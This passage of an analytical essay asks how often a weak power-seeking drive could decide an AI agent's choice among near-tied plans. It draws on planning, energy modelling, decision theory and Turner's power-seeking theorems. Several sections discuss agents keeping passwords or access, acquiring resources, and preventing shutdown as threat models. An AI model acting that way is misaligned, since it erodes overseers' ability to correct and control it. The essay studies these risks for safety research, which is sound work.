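A percentage tolerance also admits more plans when values are exponential, because the tolerance grows as the best plan improves. With a tolerance of 5 per cent, the expected number of near-optimal plans, including the best, rises roughly as n to the power 0.05. Excluding the best, the expected number rises from about a quarter at 100 plans to about one at a million.

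Whether the tolerance is a fixed amount or a percentage depends on P. The tolerance is λR, so it stays the same as long as the range R of P does. But if the agent runs a business, a plan that earns twice as much may also offer twice as much money to hold back, so R grows with U. A percentage is then more accurate, and the drive keeps some influence even when the best plan leads by a large absolute amount. Energy modellers also use percentages. *Trading off regional and overall energy system design flexibility* (2023) uses their standard definition, in which a design is near-optimal if it costs at most 1 + ε times the minimum.

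### Goals with a ceiling and open-ended goals

Many tasks that people give to AI systems have a ceiling on how well they can be done, such as a program passing all its tests or a report reaching its reader by Friday. Suppose one plan in a hundred reaches the ceiling. On average, an agent that considers 100 plans finds one such plan, and an agent that considers 10,000 finds a hundred, all equal in U. Even a pure tie-breaker can then affect which plan the agent chooses.

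A ceiling on U also rules out discoveries like A'. Once the agent knows a plan that reaches the maximum of U, no later plan can beat it, so no plan drops out of the near-optimal set as new ones are added. For goals with a ceiling, the argument that greater reach gives a weak drive more room to influence the choice of plan is correct as long as some of the new plans bring more power than the old ones.

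The good plans may be hard to find by chance, though. Sabhapandit and Majumdar's results for values with an upper limit imply that the number of rivals eventually grows in proportion to n even if plans are sparse near the limit, but n can have to be very large before this happens. In the earlier example of plans filling a ball, only one plan in 10^100 is near-optimal when a plan has a hundred details to get right. No agent will find two such plans by guessing. It has to work towards one and then search nearby, and the plans it finds that way are not independent.

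With open-ended goals, such as making money or discovering new drugs, a better plan may always exist. The number of plans close to the best then depends largely on how a plan's value arises. If the value is the sum of many independent contributions, it tends to follow a normal distribution, and plans close to the best gradually become more common as the search widens. If it is the product of many factors, as when a venture needs a good idea, a large market and competent staff, its logarithm tends to be normal instead. The value itself then has a distribution with a heavier-than-exponential tail, and the gap between the best plan and the others tends to grow as the search widens. These are general tendencies of sums and products, and the values of an actual agent's plans may well follow neither pattern.

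Scoring in whole points produces ties even without a ceiling. Daly studies how many of n values share the top score. Suppose each plan goes through a series of stages, with an even chance of passing each one, and scores a point for every stage it reaches. On average about 1.44 plans then tie for best, and there is a single winner about 72 per cent of the time. If the chance of passing each stage is only one in ten, the average rises to about 3.9. These averages hardly change however many plans the agent considers. Coarse scoring alone therefore leaves a tie to break only occasionally, whereas a ceiling produces more and more tied plans as the agent searches more widely.

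### Plans that resemble one another

All these counts assume that the plans are independent, but an agent's plans rarely are. An agent that has found A' can usually vary it by swapping the order of two steps, booking a larger machine or asking for one more permission. Suppose every distinct idea comes in 20 versions whose scores differ by less than the tolerance. The best plan then has 19 near-optimal variants, however far its idea outscores the others and however heavy the tail.

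This weakens the conclusion that the drive cannot affect the choice when one plan stands out. That conclusion holds for A' only if every version of A' with more access scores too much lower on U. The drive can have room to affect the choice because different ideas happen to score alike, and how often they do depends on the shape of the tail. Room can also come from adjusting the details of the best idea. For an open-ended goal with a heavy tail, nearly all the room will come from such adjustments.

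Weak dependence makes less difference. Sabhapandit and Majumdar simulated sequences of normal values in which each value was correlated with its neighbours and more weakly with more distant values. Crowding near the maximum differed from the independent case in short sequences, but not noticeably in long ones. They also compared their formula with a 4,000-year reconstruction of summer temperatures in western Siberia, divided into blocks of 100 or 1,000 years, and found satisfactory agreement.

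The results differ when values depend strongly on one another. *Near-extreme statistics of Brownian motion* (Perret, Comtet and colleagues, 2013) examines how much time a continuous random walk spends at each distance from its highest point. Neighbouring points on the walk have nearly the same value, so there are always other points close to the maximum. A long walk with steps of typical size 0.1 spends roughly 200 steps within 1 of its maximum, and making the walk longer hardly changes that number. An agent that searches by making small changes to its current plan produces a somewhat similar sequence, although its changes tend to improve the plan.

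Plans that an agent builds step by step are also dependent because those that begin with the same steps share part of their value. *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables* (2019) reviews a physics model with this structure, in which the energy of each path through a branching tree is the sum of the energies of its branches. The lowest path energy does not follow the distribution it would if the paths were independent. The formulas for independent values therefore help identify which features of a goal matter, but they are a poor way to predict the number of near-optimal plans in a particular task.

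### Counts from automated planning

Research on planning software provides some counts of near-optimal plans. In classical planning, a program receives a starting state, a goal and a list of permitted actions with their costs, and must find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal at low total cost. In *Top-Quality Planning*, Katz, Sohrabi and Udrea (2020) wanted programs that find every plan within a given cost. Applications such as detecting malware or working out what somebody else is planning need several plans, and Katz and colleagues consider it somewhat artificial to fix the number of plans in advance.

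A small delivery task illustrates the difficulty. Three trucks and an aeroplane must take four packages to their destinations in two cities, each with two locations. The best plans take 20 actions, and there are 6,602,112 of them. Half are reorderings of one plan, and the other half are reorderings of a second plan that uses a different truck for one leg of the journey. If the order of the actions makes no difference, the agent has two plans to choose between, and the two trucks are interchangeable.

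Katz and colleagues then ran their planner on 1,797 tasks from the international planning competitions of 1998 to 2018, with half an hour for each task. They compared it with an existing program that lists plans one by one, best first, which they stopped at a million plans. That program reached the limit on 211 tasks, and on 210 of those all million plans were optimal. The new planner, which treats all reorderings of a plan as one plan, found the complete set of optimal plans for 398 tasks, compared with 282 for the older program.

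Both programs found the complete set on about 280 tasks. On 115 of these, they listed the same number of plans, so no optimal plan had a reordering that also worked. On another 115, the older program listed several optimal plans, but they were all reorderings of a single one. One plan had 60,480 valid reorderings. The tasks both programs completed are the easier ones, since the older program fails when a plan has too many reorderings to list.

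A weak drive can affect which of millions of reorderings an agent chooses only if it responds to something that depends on the order. If P is the access that an agent has left after finishing the job, reorderings usually don't affect it, and 3.3 million plans count as one. If P also depends on how long the agent holds the access, the order matters a great deal. An agent that needs an administrator's password only for its last step can fetch it just before that step or at the start, with the same actions and the same effort. If it fetches the password at the start, it holds it throughout the job.

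The results are less informative about plans slightly worse than the best. When Katz and colleagues raised the cost limit to 120 per cent of the minimum, the number of tasks for which their planner could find the complete set of plans fell from 398 to 209. This drop would be expected if a wider tolerance admits many more plans, because larger sets take longer to list, but it doesn't show how many more.

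### Plateaus in A* search

Another measurement comes from A*, a standard method of finding the lowest-cost plan. For each state it reaches, A* adds the cost so far to an optimistic estimate of the remaining cost, and it always continues from the state with the lowest total. To prove that a plan has the lowest cost, A* has to examine every state whose total is below that plan's cost. It also has to search among the states whose total equals that cost, which form the final plateau.

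Asai and Fukunaga (2017), in *Tie-Breaking Strategies for Cost-Optimal Best First Search*, measured the size of this plateau on 1,104 tasks from the planning competitions. They changed the planner to keep going after it found a cheapest plan and examine every state with the same total. In many of the tasks, nearly all the states that A* might have to examine lay on the final plateau. In finding a route on a map, by contrast, the plateau is often a thin layer around a large searched region.

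Asai and Fukunaga also made 620 tasks in which only actions that use one important resource have a cost. In one of them, trucks deliver packages, and driving has a cost because it burns fuel, but loading and unloading have none. The final plateau tended to take up an even larger part of the search in these tasks. Asai and Fukunaga argue that people with practical problems often want to minimise a single resource such as fuel. Such an objective leaves every other feature of the plan open, including features that a weak drive might respond to.

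A state on the plateau isn't necessarily part of an optimal plan. Because A* uses an optimistic estimate, a state's estimated total can match that of an optimal plan even when every plan through that state is worse. The plateau therefore mixes real ties with apparent ones that a better estimate would remove. In the tasks with free actions, some ties are certainly real, since adding free steps to an optimal plan leaves it optimal. The plateau's size shows only how often A* has to choose among tied states, and the choice itself depends on what else breaks ties in the search software.

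### Near-optimal designs for power systems

Near-optimal plans can't be counted when a plan's quantities can vary continuously, because there are infinitely many of them. Energy modellers instead measure something closer to room. In *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model*, Neumann and Brown (2019) used a model of the European electricity system that divides the continent into 100 regions and a year into two-hour periods. They first found the cheapest combination of wind, solar, storage and power lines. They then allowed the cost to rise by a small percentage and looked for the design with the most, or the least, of a particular technology. If P is the amount of that technology, the design with the most of it gives the room directly.

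They solved the model 1,968 times for different technologies, countries, cost limits and emission targets. The number of runs doesn't measure how many good designs exist. For a system with no greenhouse gas emissions, an extra cost of 0.5 per cent allowed onshore wind capacity to vary by about 200 gigawatts in either direction, and offshore wind capacity by about 150. Because one largely replaces the other, total wind capacity could vary by only about 100 gigawatts. Europe could do without onshore wind at an extra cost of 4 per cent, and without offshore wind at 7.5 per cent.

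A planner with even a very mild dislike of onshore wind would choose the design with 200 gigawatts less of it over the cheapest one. The cheapest system costs 246 billion euros a year, so half a per cent more is about 1.2 billion, or about 6 million euros a year for each gigawatt avoided. On the model's assumptions, owning and maintaining a gigawatt of onshore wind costs nearly 120 million euros a year, so the dislike has to add only about a twentieth to that cost.

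The near-optimal designs also have much in common. Even when allowed to cost 10 per cent more than the cheapest design, an emission-free system needs more than 500 gigawatts of wind power, about two thirds of the amount in the cheapest design, along with some hydrogen storage and some new power lines. A planner may be able to change one part of the system a great deal and another only slightly, depending on whether each part has a substitute.

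Later work maps the near-optimal set more completely. *Modeling all alternative solutions for highly renewable energy systems* (2020) first determines the boundary of the set and then draws sample designs from inside it. Hajikazemi and Steinke (2026), in *G-ORACLE*, developed a faster method that also guarantees how closely the result approximates the true set. They applied it to a European model with 34 regions and considered all designs within 5 per cent of the lowest cost. The capacities could vary as follows:

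| Technology | Least | Most |
|---|---|---|
| Onshore wind | 236 GW | 535 GW |
| Solar panels at a fixed angle | 184 GW | 1,290 GW |
| Solar panels that follow the sun | 0 GW | 964 GW |
| Gas turbines | 220 GW | 366 GW |
| Batteries | 0 GWh | 2,336 GWh |

A planner can't choose a value from each row independently, because going to the extreme on one technology uses up the tolerance for the others. The method took 247 rounds to describe which combinations are possible, and the resulting eight-dimensional shape had more than 138,000 corners. The range is the relevant measure for a single weak drive, but a planner with several weak preferences has much less freedom than the separate ranges suggest.

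These models use percentages of a large total and treat the cost of each technology as known. Treating costs as known probably overstates how well a planner could tell which designs cost little more than the cheapest. According to Hajikazemi and Steinke, a follow-up study by Neumann and Brown found that some near-optimal designs stay near-optimal when costs are uncertain, so at least some of the planner's freedom to choose doesn't depend on knowing the exact costs.

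Neumann and Brown also compared stricter and looser limits on emissions. A stricter limit permits fewer designs, and an earlier study of a global energy model had found that it left planners less freedom in what to build. In Neumann and Brown's model, a stricter limit made more technologies indispensable, but it also widened the ranges of near-optimal capacity, measured in gigawatts, because a system without fossil fuels has to build more capacity in total.

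## Finer discrimination: which ties disappear and which remain

The counts of near-optimal plans so far assume that the agent knows each plan's value. But an agent has to estimate these values, and some plans that seem tied actually differ in value. The argument for expecting a weak drive to have less influence is that better estimates remove these false ties, leaving none for the drive to break.

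### Differences too small to notice

Psychologists call the smallest change a person can detect a just-noticeable difference. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, applied the idea to preferences. Economists had usually assumed that someone who is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, is also indifferent between A and C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the classic counterexample, a row of 1,000 cups of coffee in which each cup contains one more grain of sugar than the one before. People can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but they can tell the first cup from the last.

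Luce described a class of preferences, called semiorders, that allow for this. In the simplest version, the agent prefers x to y only if

u(x) > u(y) + j,

where j is the just-noticeable difference. When two options lie closer together than j, "no preference" means only that the agent detects no difference. Jamison and Lau (1973), in *Semiorders and the Theory of Choice*, point out that the usual assumption implies virtually perfect powers of discrimination.

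Suppose an agent can't detect differences of less than 0.1 points in task score, and chooses the plan with more access whenever it detects no difference. It considers a long series of plans, each of which scores 0.09 points less than the one before and gives it one more unit of access. If it compares each plan only with its current one, it accepts every step, and after 100 steps it has given up 9 points. If it compares each plan with the best it has known, it accepts one step and refuses the next, because two steps would lose 0.18 points. The philosopher Warren Quinn invented a similar case about a person who receives $10,000 for each imperceptible increase in pain and ends up in agony.

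If the agent's just-noticeable difference, j, falls to 0.01, it notices the loss from the first step and refuses it. But if access also comes in smaller portions, with 0.009 points lost for each tenth of a unit, the agent drifts as far as before in more steps. Better discrimination stops the drift only when the available plans differ by more than j. If the agent instead compares every plan with the best one it knows, it loses at most j, whatever the value of j.

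### Why exact ties are rare

If two plans' values are drawn independently from a continuous distribution, the probability of an exact tie is zero, because the second value would have to equal the first and a continuous distribution gives any single number zero probability. The same is true for any finite number of plans, since there are finitely many pairs and each has zero probability of a tie. Near-ties can still occur. If values are uniform between 0 and 1, two plans fall within a distance d of each other with probability 2d − d², which is about 2 per cent for d = 0.01 and two in a million for d = 0.000001.

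If a goal assigns values in this way, every tie the agent perceives comes from the limits of its estimates. But this result depends on drawing a separate value for each plan, and someone who asks for a report by Friday hasn't assigned one to every way the report might arrive.

### Estimation error and the number of plans

Suppose the agent considers n plans whose true values are uniform between 0 and 1, and its estimates of those values typically err by σ. It can't reliably tell the best plan from plans that are worse by less than about σ, and there are roughly nσ of those.

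| Plans considered n | Typical error σ | Plans that look as good as the best |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 0.0005 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.5 |

An agent that considers a hundred times as many plans and estimates them a hundred times more accurately faces as many apparent ties as before. The number of ties rises if the number of plans grows faster than the accuracy of the estimates, and falls if it grows more slowly.

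Under other distributions, finer discrimination affects the number of apparent ties more than wider search does. With exponentially distributed values, wider search adds no plans close to the best, so any gain in accuracy reduces the number of apparent ties. With normally distributed values, going from 100 plans to a million roughly doubles the number of plans close to the best, so halving the error offsets a ten-thousandfold increase in search. The two effects are comparable only when values have a ceiling and many plans lie just below it.

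Accuracy can take a lot of computation, however. Suppose the agent estimates each plan's value by averaging the results of independent simulations. The error falls with the square root of the number of runs, so cutting it to a hundredth takes 10,000 times as many runs per plan. If the agent also considers a hundred times as many plans, it needs a million times as many runs in total to keep the number of apparent ties at 5. It can reduce this total by dropping poor plans early and using more of its runs on the leaders. With uniform values, the total needed to identify the best plan then grows roughly with the square of the number of plans, so a hundred times as many plans take about 10,000 times as many runs. An agent that learns how its plans work, and can calculate a result it used to simulate, doesn't need these extra runs. If its simulator contains a systematic error, more runs won't average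 it out.

An agent can usually compare two versions of one plan more accurately than two unrelated plans, because most of its error is common to both versions and cancels out. If the errors in two estimates each have standard deviation σ and their correlation is 0.99, the error in the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.14σ. The agent therefore learns to distinguish the many small variations on a single good idea first. Those variations can leave room for a weak drive to influence its choice even when the idea is far better than all others.

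Checking whether two plans are really tied may not be worthwhile for the agent, though. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the standard definition of the value of information, which is the expected value of the best decision made with the information minus that of the best decision made without it. Suppose two plans look equal, and the true difference between them is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01 points. Finding out which is better gains the agent 0.004 points on average. If checking would lose it more than that, an agent that cares only about U will leave the tie unresolved, and a weak drive can determine which plan it chooses. The number of apparent ties that remain therefore depends on how much the agent would lose by checking, as well as on how accurate it could be if it tried.

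### What the agent does with an uncertain estimate

The count nσ matters if the agent treats plans within its margin of error as tied and uses P to choose among them. If the best plan has five such rivals and access is spread evenly from 0 to 10 units, the highest access among the six plans averages about 8.6 units. But an agent that maximises U + λP need not follow this rule. It might take its estimates at face value, or discount them according to their reliability, as statisticians recommend.

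The earlier example illustrates the difference. It has 100 plans with normally distributed values (standard deviation 1) and a weight of 0.02, and an agent that ignored access would keep 5 units on average. The table gives the average access kept when the agent knows each plan's access but estimates U with an error of σ.

| Error σ | Agent that discounts unreliable estimates | Agent that takes estimates at face value |
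|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| 0 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

The agent discounts an estimate by dividing its distance from the average by 1 + σ². With an error of σ = 10, a plan that seems to be 5 points better than average counts as only about 0.05 points better. All the plans then look nearly alike in U, so access, worth up to 0.2 points, determines most choices. As the estimates improve, real differences in U determine more of the choices and the drive has less influence. This fits the argument from finer discrimination.

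Removing large random errors seems to give the drive slightly more influence, not less. The errors make some plans look far better than they are, and a drive worth at most 0.2 points is too small to outweigh them.

Both columns end at 5.4 units, the drive's influence when the agent knows every value exactly. Perfect discrimination would reduce this to 5 only if the drive were a pure tie-breaker.

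### Ties that better estimates leave in place

An agent can be genuinely indifferent between plans because its goal has a ceiling or a threshold, because the plans are symmetric, or because the goal ignores some feature of the world. A student who only needs to pass is indifferent between 60 and 90 marks, a courier is indifferent between two identical vans, and a person who wants a correct calculation may not care what colour the chart is.

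Uncertainty about the result can break some of these ties. Suppose a report is worth 90 points if it arrives by Friday and nothing otherwise. A plan that aims for Wednesday might have a 99.9 per cent chance of meeting the deadline, and one that aims for Thursday 99.5 per cent. Both plans earn 90 points if they succeed, but their expected scores are 89.91 and 89.55. An agent that can estimate such probabilities will prefer the first plan unless the second brings enough of something else. If each unit of access has a weight of 0.02, the second plan would need 18 extra units to make up the difference.

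The two vans may also turn out to differ once the courier knows that one has older tyres. Features that are irrelevant to the goal may slightly affect features that are relevant. A good forecaster finds more of these connections than a poor one, so ties between plans are scarcer than ties between outcomes. Plans remain tied when they have exactly the same chance of success, and the tie is most secure when they differ only in something that happens too late to matter. If U depends only on whether the report arrives by Friday, nothing the agent does on Saturday can change it. A plan to hand back its passwords on Saturday therefore ties exactly with a plan to keep them, and better forecasting will never separate the two.

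An objection is that a real agent might have preferences about everything. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes "small world" decisions, in which different acts can lead to the same outcome, from "grand world" decisions, in which different acts always lead to different outcomes and the agent may care about the differences. Gallow thinks real agents face grand-world decisions. If an agent's desires about such outcomes were drawn at random from a continuous distribution, it would almost never be indifferent between them. Yudkowsky expects much the same of a superintelligence with many goals.

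But Gallow assumes random desires for the sake of argument, and grants that training an AI system for a task may well make it more likely to want to do that task. How much genuine indifference survives therefore depends partly on how the system got its goal. If people specify a narrow goal and training instils it faithfully, the system is indifferent between many options. If the system instead ends up with a mix of desires that nobody chose, there may be hardly any exact ties, though many of the differences between options could still be too small to outweigh a drive with a positive weight.

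### Plans that the agent cannot rank

An agent may also lack a preference between two plans even when it doesn't consider them equal and hasn't failed to see which is better. Standard decision theory rules this out by assuming that preferences are complete, which *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) defines as requiring that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

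The usual argument for a third possibility relies on a small improvement to one option. The philosopher Ruth Chang describes somebody choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a philosopher, neither of which seems better. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary makes the legal career better than it was. If the original careers had been exactly tied, the improved legal career would now be better than the philosophical one. To many people it doesn't seem to be, so neither original career was better than, worse than, or equally as good as the other.

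Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, objects that the argument assumes transitivity, the principle that if one option is better than a second, and the second is as good as a third, then the first is better than the third. Anyone who would rather keep completeness can accept that the original careers tie and conclude that transitivity fails. Luce's semiorders have this pattern. If the legal career is worth 0, the improved version 1.2 and the philosophical career 0.6, an agent that notices only differences above 1 will prefer the improved legal career to the original but see no difference between the philosophical career and either legal one.

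A series of improvements helps to separate the explanations. Suppose the salary rises twice and the agent notices each rise. The best and worst versions of the legal career are then more than two just-noticeable differences apart, so no philosophical career can be within one of both. If the agent still has no preference between philosophy and any of the three versions, a single just-noticeable difference can't explain the lack of preference. The agent may still be uncertain, because comparing law with philosophy is much harder than comparing two salaries. Raleigh attributes this view to Donald Regan, who holds that fully rational agents in such cases should judge only that they don't know which option is better.

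The better test is then what happens as the agent learns more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls incompleteness uniquely resolvable if reflection or new information would reveal a single underlying ranking. This kind is close to apparent indifference, and greater discrimination should remove it. Incompleteness can also be multiply resolvable, when several rankings would be equally legitimate, or irresolvable, when the agent can't put the advantages of the two options on a common scale. Better estimates don't resolve either of these kinds.

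One common model gives such an agent several utility functions and has it prefer one plan to another only when all of them agree. Suppose the main objective consists of speed and thoroughness, with no rate of exchange between them. Plan X scores 90 for speed and 60 for thoroughness, and plan Y scores 60 and 90. The agent prefers neither plan, and adding a point to one of X's scores doesn't change that. Neither does a slight liking for power that adds 0.1 points to both of Y's scores. So a weak drive that is simply added to the agent's other considerations doesn't give it a preference between such plans.

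But the agent still has to act, and if it uses P to settle cases where it has no preference, it will choose Y for a trivial amount of extra access and lose 30 points of speed. The limit of λR on the loss a weak drive can cause doesn't apply here, because it assumes a single main objective and a drive whose gains must make up for any loss on that objective.

Wider search makes such cases more frequent. If speed and thoroughness are independent and no two of the n plans tie on either, the expected number of plans that no other plan beats on both is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. That is about 5 for 100 plans, 10 for 10,000 and 14 for a million. The number grows even though the agent knows every score exactly.

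Some researchers want to use incomplete preferences to make AI systems safer. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) sets out a theorem by Elliott Thornley about agents that can influence whether somebody presses their shutdown button. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses the button will reliably try to prevent the pressing, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably press the button itself. Exact indifference offers little protection, because a slight advantage on either side creates a preference. Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Such an agent has no preference between a short course of events and a long one, even if the long one is slightly improved.

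Thorstad argues that solutions developed for the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance, so developers need good evidence of the danger before accepting them. A separate difficulty arises if the agent has a weak preference for staying in operation and uses it to settle whatever its other preferences leave open. That weak preference will have the most effect on the choice between long and short runs, which the other preferences don't settle.

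Another proposal, in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), gives shutdown instructions absolute priority over the agent's other tasks, which then only break ties between plans. If the priority concerns a yes-or-no matter, such as whether the agent has evaded an instruction, many plans tie and the tasks decide among them. If it concerns the probability that a shutdown would succeed, an accurate agent will find tiny differences between nearly all its plans and choose by those alone. Finer discrimination would then leave the tasks with no influence on its choice.

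### Judging power more accurately

A more discriminating agent distinguishes plans more finely by P as well as by U. A crude agent that favors power may not know which of several tied plans would bring it more power. For example, it may prefer an administrator's password that expires the next day to an ordinary account that would let it create other accounts.

Suppose the power gained from tied plans is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 units. If an agent estimates this power with an error of 9 units and picks the highest estimate among five tied plans, it gains about 1.1 units over the average. An agent that knows the power exactly gains 1.7 units from just two tied plans, nearly as much as the first agent would gain from twenty. Greater accuracy about U could reduce the five tied plans to two, and greater accuracy about P would more than make up for the loss.

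This effect doesn't apply to an agent that has a single best plan and considers power only to break ties, since it gains nothing from knowing how much power the other plans would have brought. It also doesn't apply if P is easy to measure, such as the number of machines the agent controls, which a less capable agent can count just as well. But the long-term value of a contact, a permission or a reputation is hard to judge, and a more capable agent would probably judge it considerably better.

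### When the main objective breaks the tie

When an agent stops being indifferent between plans, its main objective may favour the one that gives it more power. Suppose an agent has delivered its report and is deciding whether to keep its access until Friday. If it sees no effect on the task, it chooses at random and keeps the access half the time. A more accurate agent works out that with the access it could correct a late mistake, which raises the chance of success from 99.90 to 99.91 per cent. If keeping the access has no downside, this agent keeps it every time. It ends up with more power because it is no longer indifferent, even though it has no liking for power.

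Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) takes this reasoning to its extreme. Bostrom describes an AI system whose goal is to make a million paperclips. Even after it has made them, the system has reason to continue, because a reasonable agent never becomes completely certain that it has succeeded. It may have miscounted, or some of the paperclips may not meet the specification. Counting them again raises the probability of success very slightly, so it has a higher expected value than stopping. The same holds for acquiring more resources to count with.

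The argument depends on how much utility the agent loses by checking. In the 2012 version, where the goal is 32 paperclips, Bostrom says that the agent keeps testing, and acquiring the means to test, as long as no alternative has a higher expected utility. Suppose success is worth 100 points, the chance of failure is 0.1 per cent, and each check halves that chance. The first check adds 0.05 points of expected utility, the second 0.025, and so on. If each check also uses up 0.001 points, the agent stops after six. If each uses up 0.0001 points, it stops after nine. Only an agent that loses nothing by checking continues indefinitely.

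Bostrom expects the cost of resources to fall steeply as technology matures, so an advanced agent could find expansion worthwhile even for marginal benefits. Gallow replies that a cost is whatever the agent doesn't want, so assuming that costs shrink as intelligence grows requires assuming something about the agent's desires. An agent that wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery by stopping to gather resources. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but doesn't pursue it, because of the time it would take.

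Gallow also proves a more general result: if an agent's desires are drawn at random in a way that favours no outcome over any other, then for any two acts it is as likely to prefer the first as the second. A tie between two acts is therefore equally likely to break either way. With three or more acts, the agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In one illustration, the chances of choosing the three acts are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent, so none is close to certain. In sequences of decisions, the agent also leans towards acts that allow it more choices later. Gallow doesn't equate having more choices with having power, though the two can overlap.

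Bostrom's agent, however, has a task that it may have failed at, rather than random desires. Extra control nearly always helps a little with such a goal. Many of the jobs that people give to AI systems are like this, and for them Bostrom's argument seems sound up to the point where the drawbacks of further action outweigh the benefit. Fewer ties can then mean more power-seeking, because the agent goes from having no reason to keep control to having a slight one.

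A natural remedy is to require less certainty. *A Little Puzzle about Termination* considers an agent that aims to achieve its goal with some probability p below 1, and objects that the agent could never be fully certain of having reached p either. This regress arises if the agent treats reaching p as another fact to verify. A program that halts when its computed probability passes 99 per cent avoids the regress, because it follows a rule for halting and does not try to make the result more certain. But the rule makes every plan above 99 per cent acceptable, and a weak drive can then determine which one the agent chooses.

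Deadlines involve the same exchange. The reading-group post *Superintelligence 12* suggests that short time horizons would make long-term investments in infrastructure less valuable to an agent. If the paperclips have to exist by midnight, counting them the next day can't change whether they did, so the main objective then gives the agent no reason to acquire more resources. But it also gives the agent no reason to return the ones it has, so even a very slight preference for power would be enough to make it keep them.

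## What the power-seeking and retargetability theorems count

In 2021, Turner and colleagues proved theorems about how many goals make keeping power the best option, and most later theorems about power-seeking build on theirs. The theorems formalize guesses such as that an agent with no reason either to return its passwords or to keep them will probably keep them if it has two ways to return them and hundreds of ways to keep and use them. The disagreement about weak drives is instead about how many good plans there are for one goal.

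### Left, right or shut down

Turner and colleagues explain their results with an environment of eight states. From the start state, the agent can go left, go right or shut down. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave. Left and right each lead to a room with an entrance state and, beyond it, an upper and a lower state. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either the upper or the lower state, or move between them. The left-hand room is the same, except that the agent cannot stay in the upper state and must move to the lower one. Once in a room, the agent cannot return to the start state.

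A reward function gives each state a number, which the agent collects for every step it spends there, discounted by a factor of γ per step. The value of a policy is therefore the sum of each state's reward times the agent's discounted visits to that state. The list of these discounted visits is the policy's visit distribution. With γ = 0.9, an agent that goes right and settles in the lower state makes 1 discounted visit to the start, 0.9 to the entrance and 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1 to the lower state. An agent that shuts down makes 1 discounted visit to the start and 9 to the shutdown state.

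The optimal policy set for a reward function contains every policy that achieves the highest possible value. For example, if only the lower right state has a reward, the optimal policies go right, straight to that state, and stay there.

Shutting down allows one visit distribution, going left allows four and going right allows six. On the left, the agent can go to the lower or the upper state first, and then either settle in the lower state or keep alternating. On the right, it has the same four options and can also settle in the upper state, either directly or after visiting the lower one. Swapping the left and right labels of the entrances, the lower states and the upper states turns the four visit distributions on the left into four of the six on the right. In the theorem's terms, the right-hand set contains a copy of the left-hand set.

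### A majority within each orbit

Take any reward function that makes left better than right, and swap the rewards of the matching states. The right-hand room now offers everything that the left-hand room offered before, at the same rewards, and the left-hand room offers only part of what the right-hand room did. So

new right ≥ old left > old right ≥ new left,

and right has become better than left. Every reward function that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, and no two of them share a partner.

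The orbit of a reward function is the set of all versions made by reassigning its rewards among the states. When Turner and colleagues write that going right is better for "most" reward functions, they mean that in every orbit, at least as many members favour going right as going left.

Left and right can also tie, though. Suppose one state has a reward of 1 and the others have none. The orbit has eight members, one for each place the reward could be. Three favour left, three favour right, one favours shutdown, and one makes no difference because the reward is at the start. If one state has a penalty instead, two members favour right, one favours left, and five make no difference between them. Right does better because an agent there can settle in whichever state has no penalty, while an agent on the left has to keep returning to the lower state. We can't tell from the theorem alone whether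 a given orbit has a large majority, a small one or a tie.

Shutdown does worse if the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run, because shutdown is then one of four states in which it could settle for good. Turner and colleagues proved that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least half of every orbit. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, which Turner wrote with Prasad Tadepalli in 2022, raised this bound to three quarters.

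The 2021 paper also defines power as the best value the agent can reach from a state, averaged over many reward functions and excluding the reward for the state it is already in. If rewards are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the shutdown state has power 1/2 and the lower right state has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. Power in this sense is a means to many possible goals, whereas P represents a liking for power. The option with more power is not always optimal for most goals. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the first action is optimal for only a third of random reward functions.

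### Several copies and other ways of choosing

The 2022 paper also gives a lower bound on the size of the majority and covers agents that aren't optimal. Suppose a set of outcomes B contains n copies of a set A. Then, for a wide range of decision rules, at least n times as many permutations of the agent's goal favour B as favour A.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with a simplified Pac-Man game. The agent can go left and die at once by running into a ghost, or go right and get either a cherry or an apple. Suppose it assigns the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes in some order.

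| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Two thirds of the permutations favour survival. If the ghost swaps utilities with the cherry, each row that favours the ghost becomes one that favours survival. Swapping with the apple instead gives a different row that favours survival. These swaps therefore turn the top two rows into all four rows below them. In general, the proof requires n permutations that each redirect the choice from A to B. They must lead to goals the agent could have, and no two may lead to the same goal.

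A decision procedure that can be redirected in this way is retargetable, even if it chooses badly. An agent that always picks the outcome with the lowest utility also survives under four of the six permutations. An agent that ignores its utilities and picks at random survives two thirds of the time under all six. Only an agent that runs into the ghost whatever its goal fails the test. Proposition A.11 in the paper covers seven decision rules, including satisficing, where the agent accepts anything above a threshold, and quantilizing, where it picks at random from the top few per cent of its options.

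The size of the majority also depends on the list of goals. Turner and Tadepalli describe an agent that receives a number from 1 to 6 and runs into the ghost only if the number is 1. The agent faces the same three outcomes, but now survives for five of the six numbers.

### Exploration in Montezuma's Revenge

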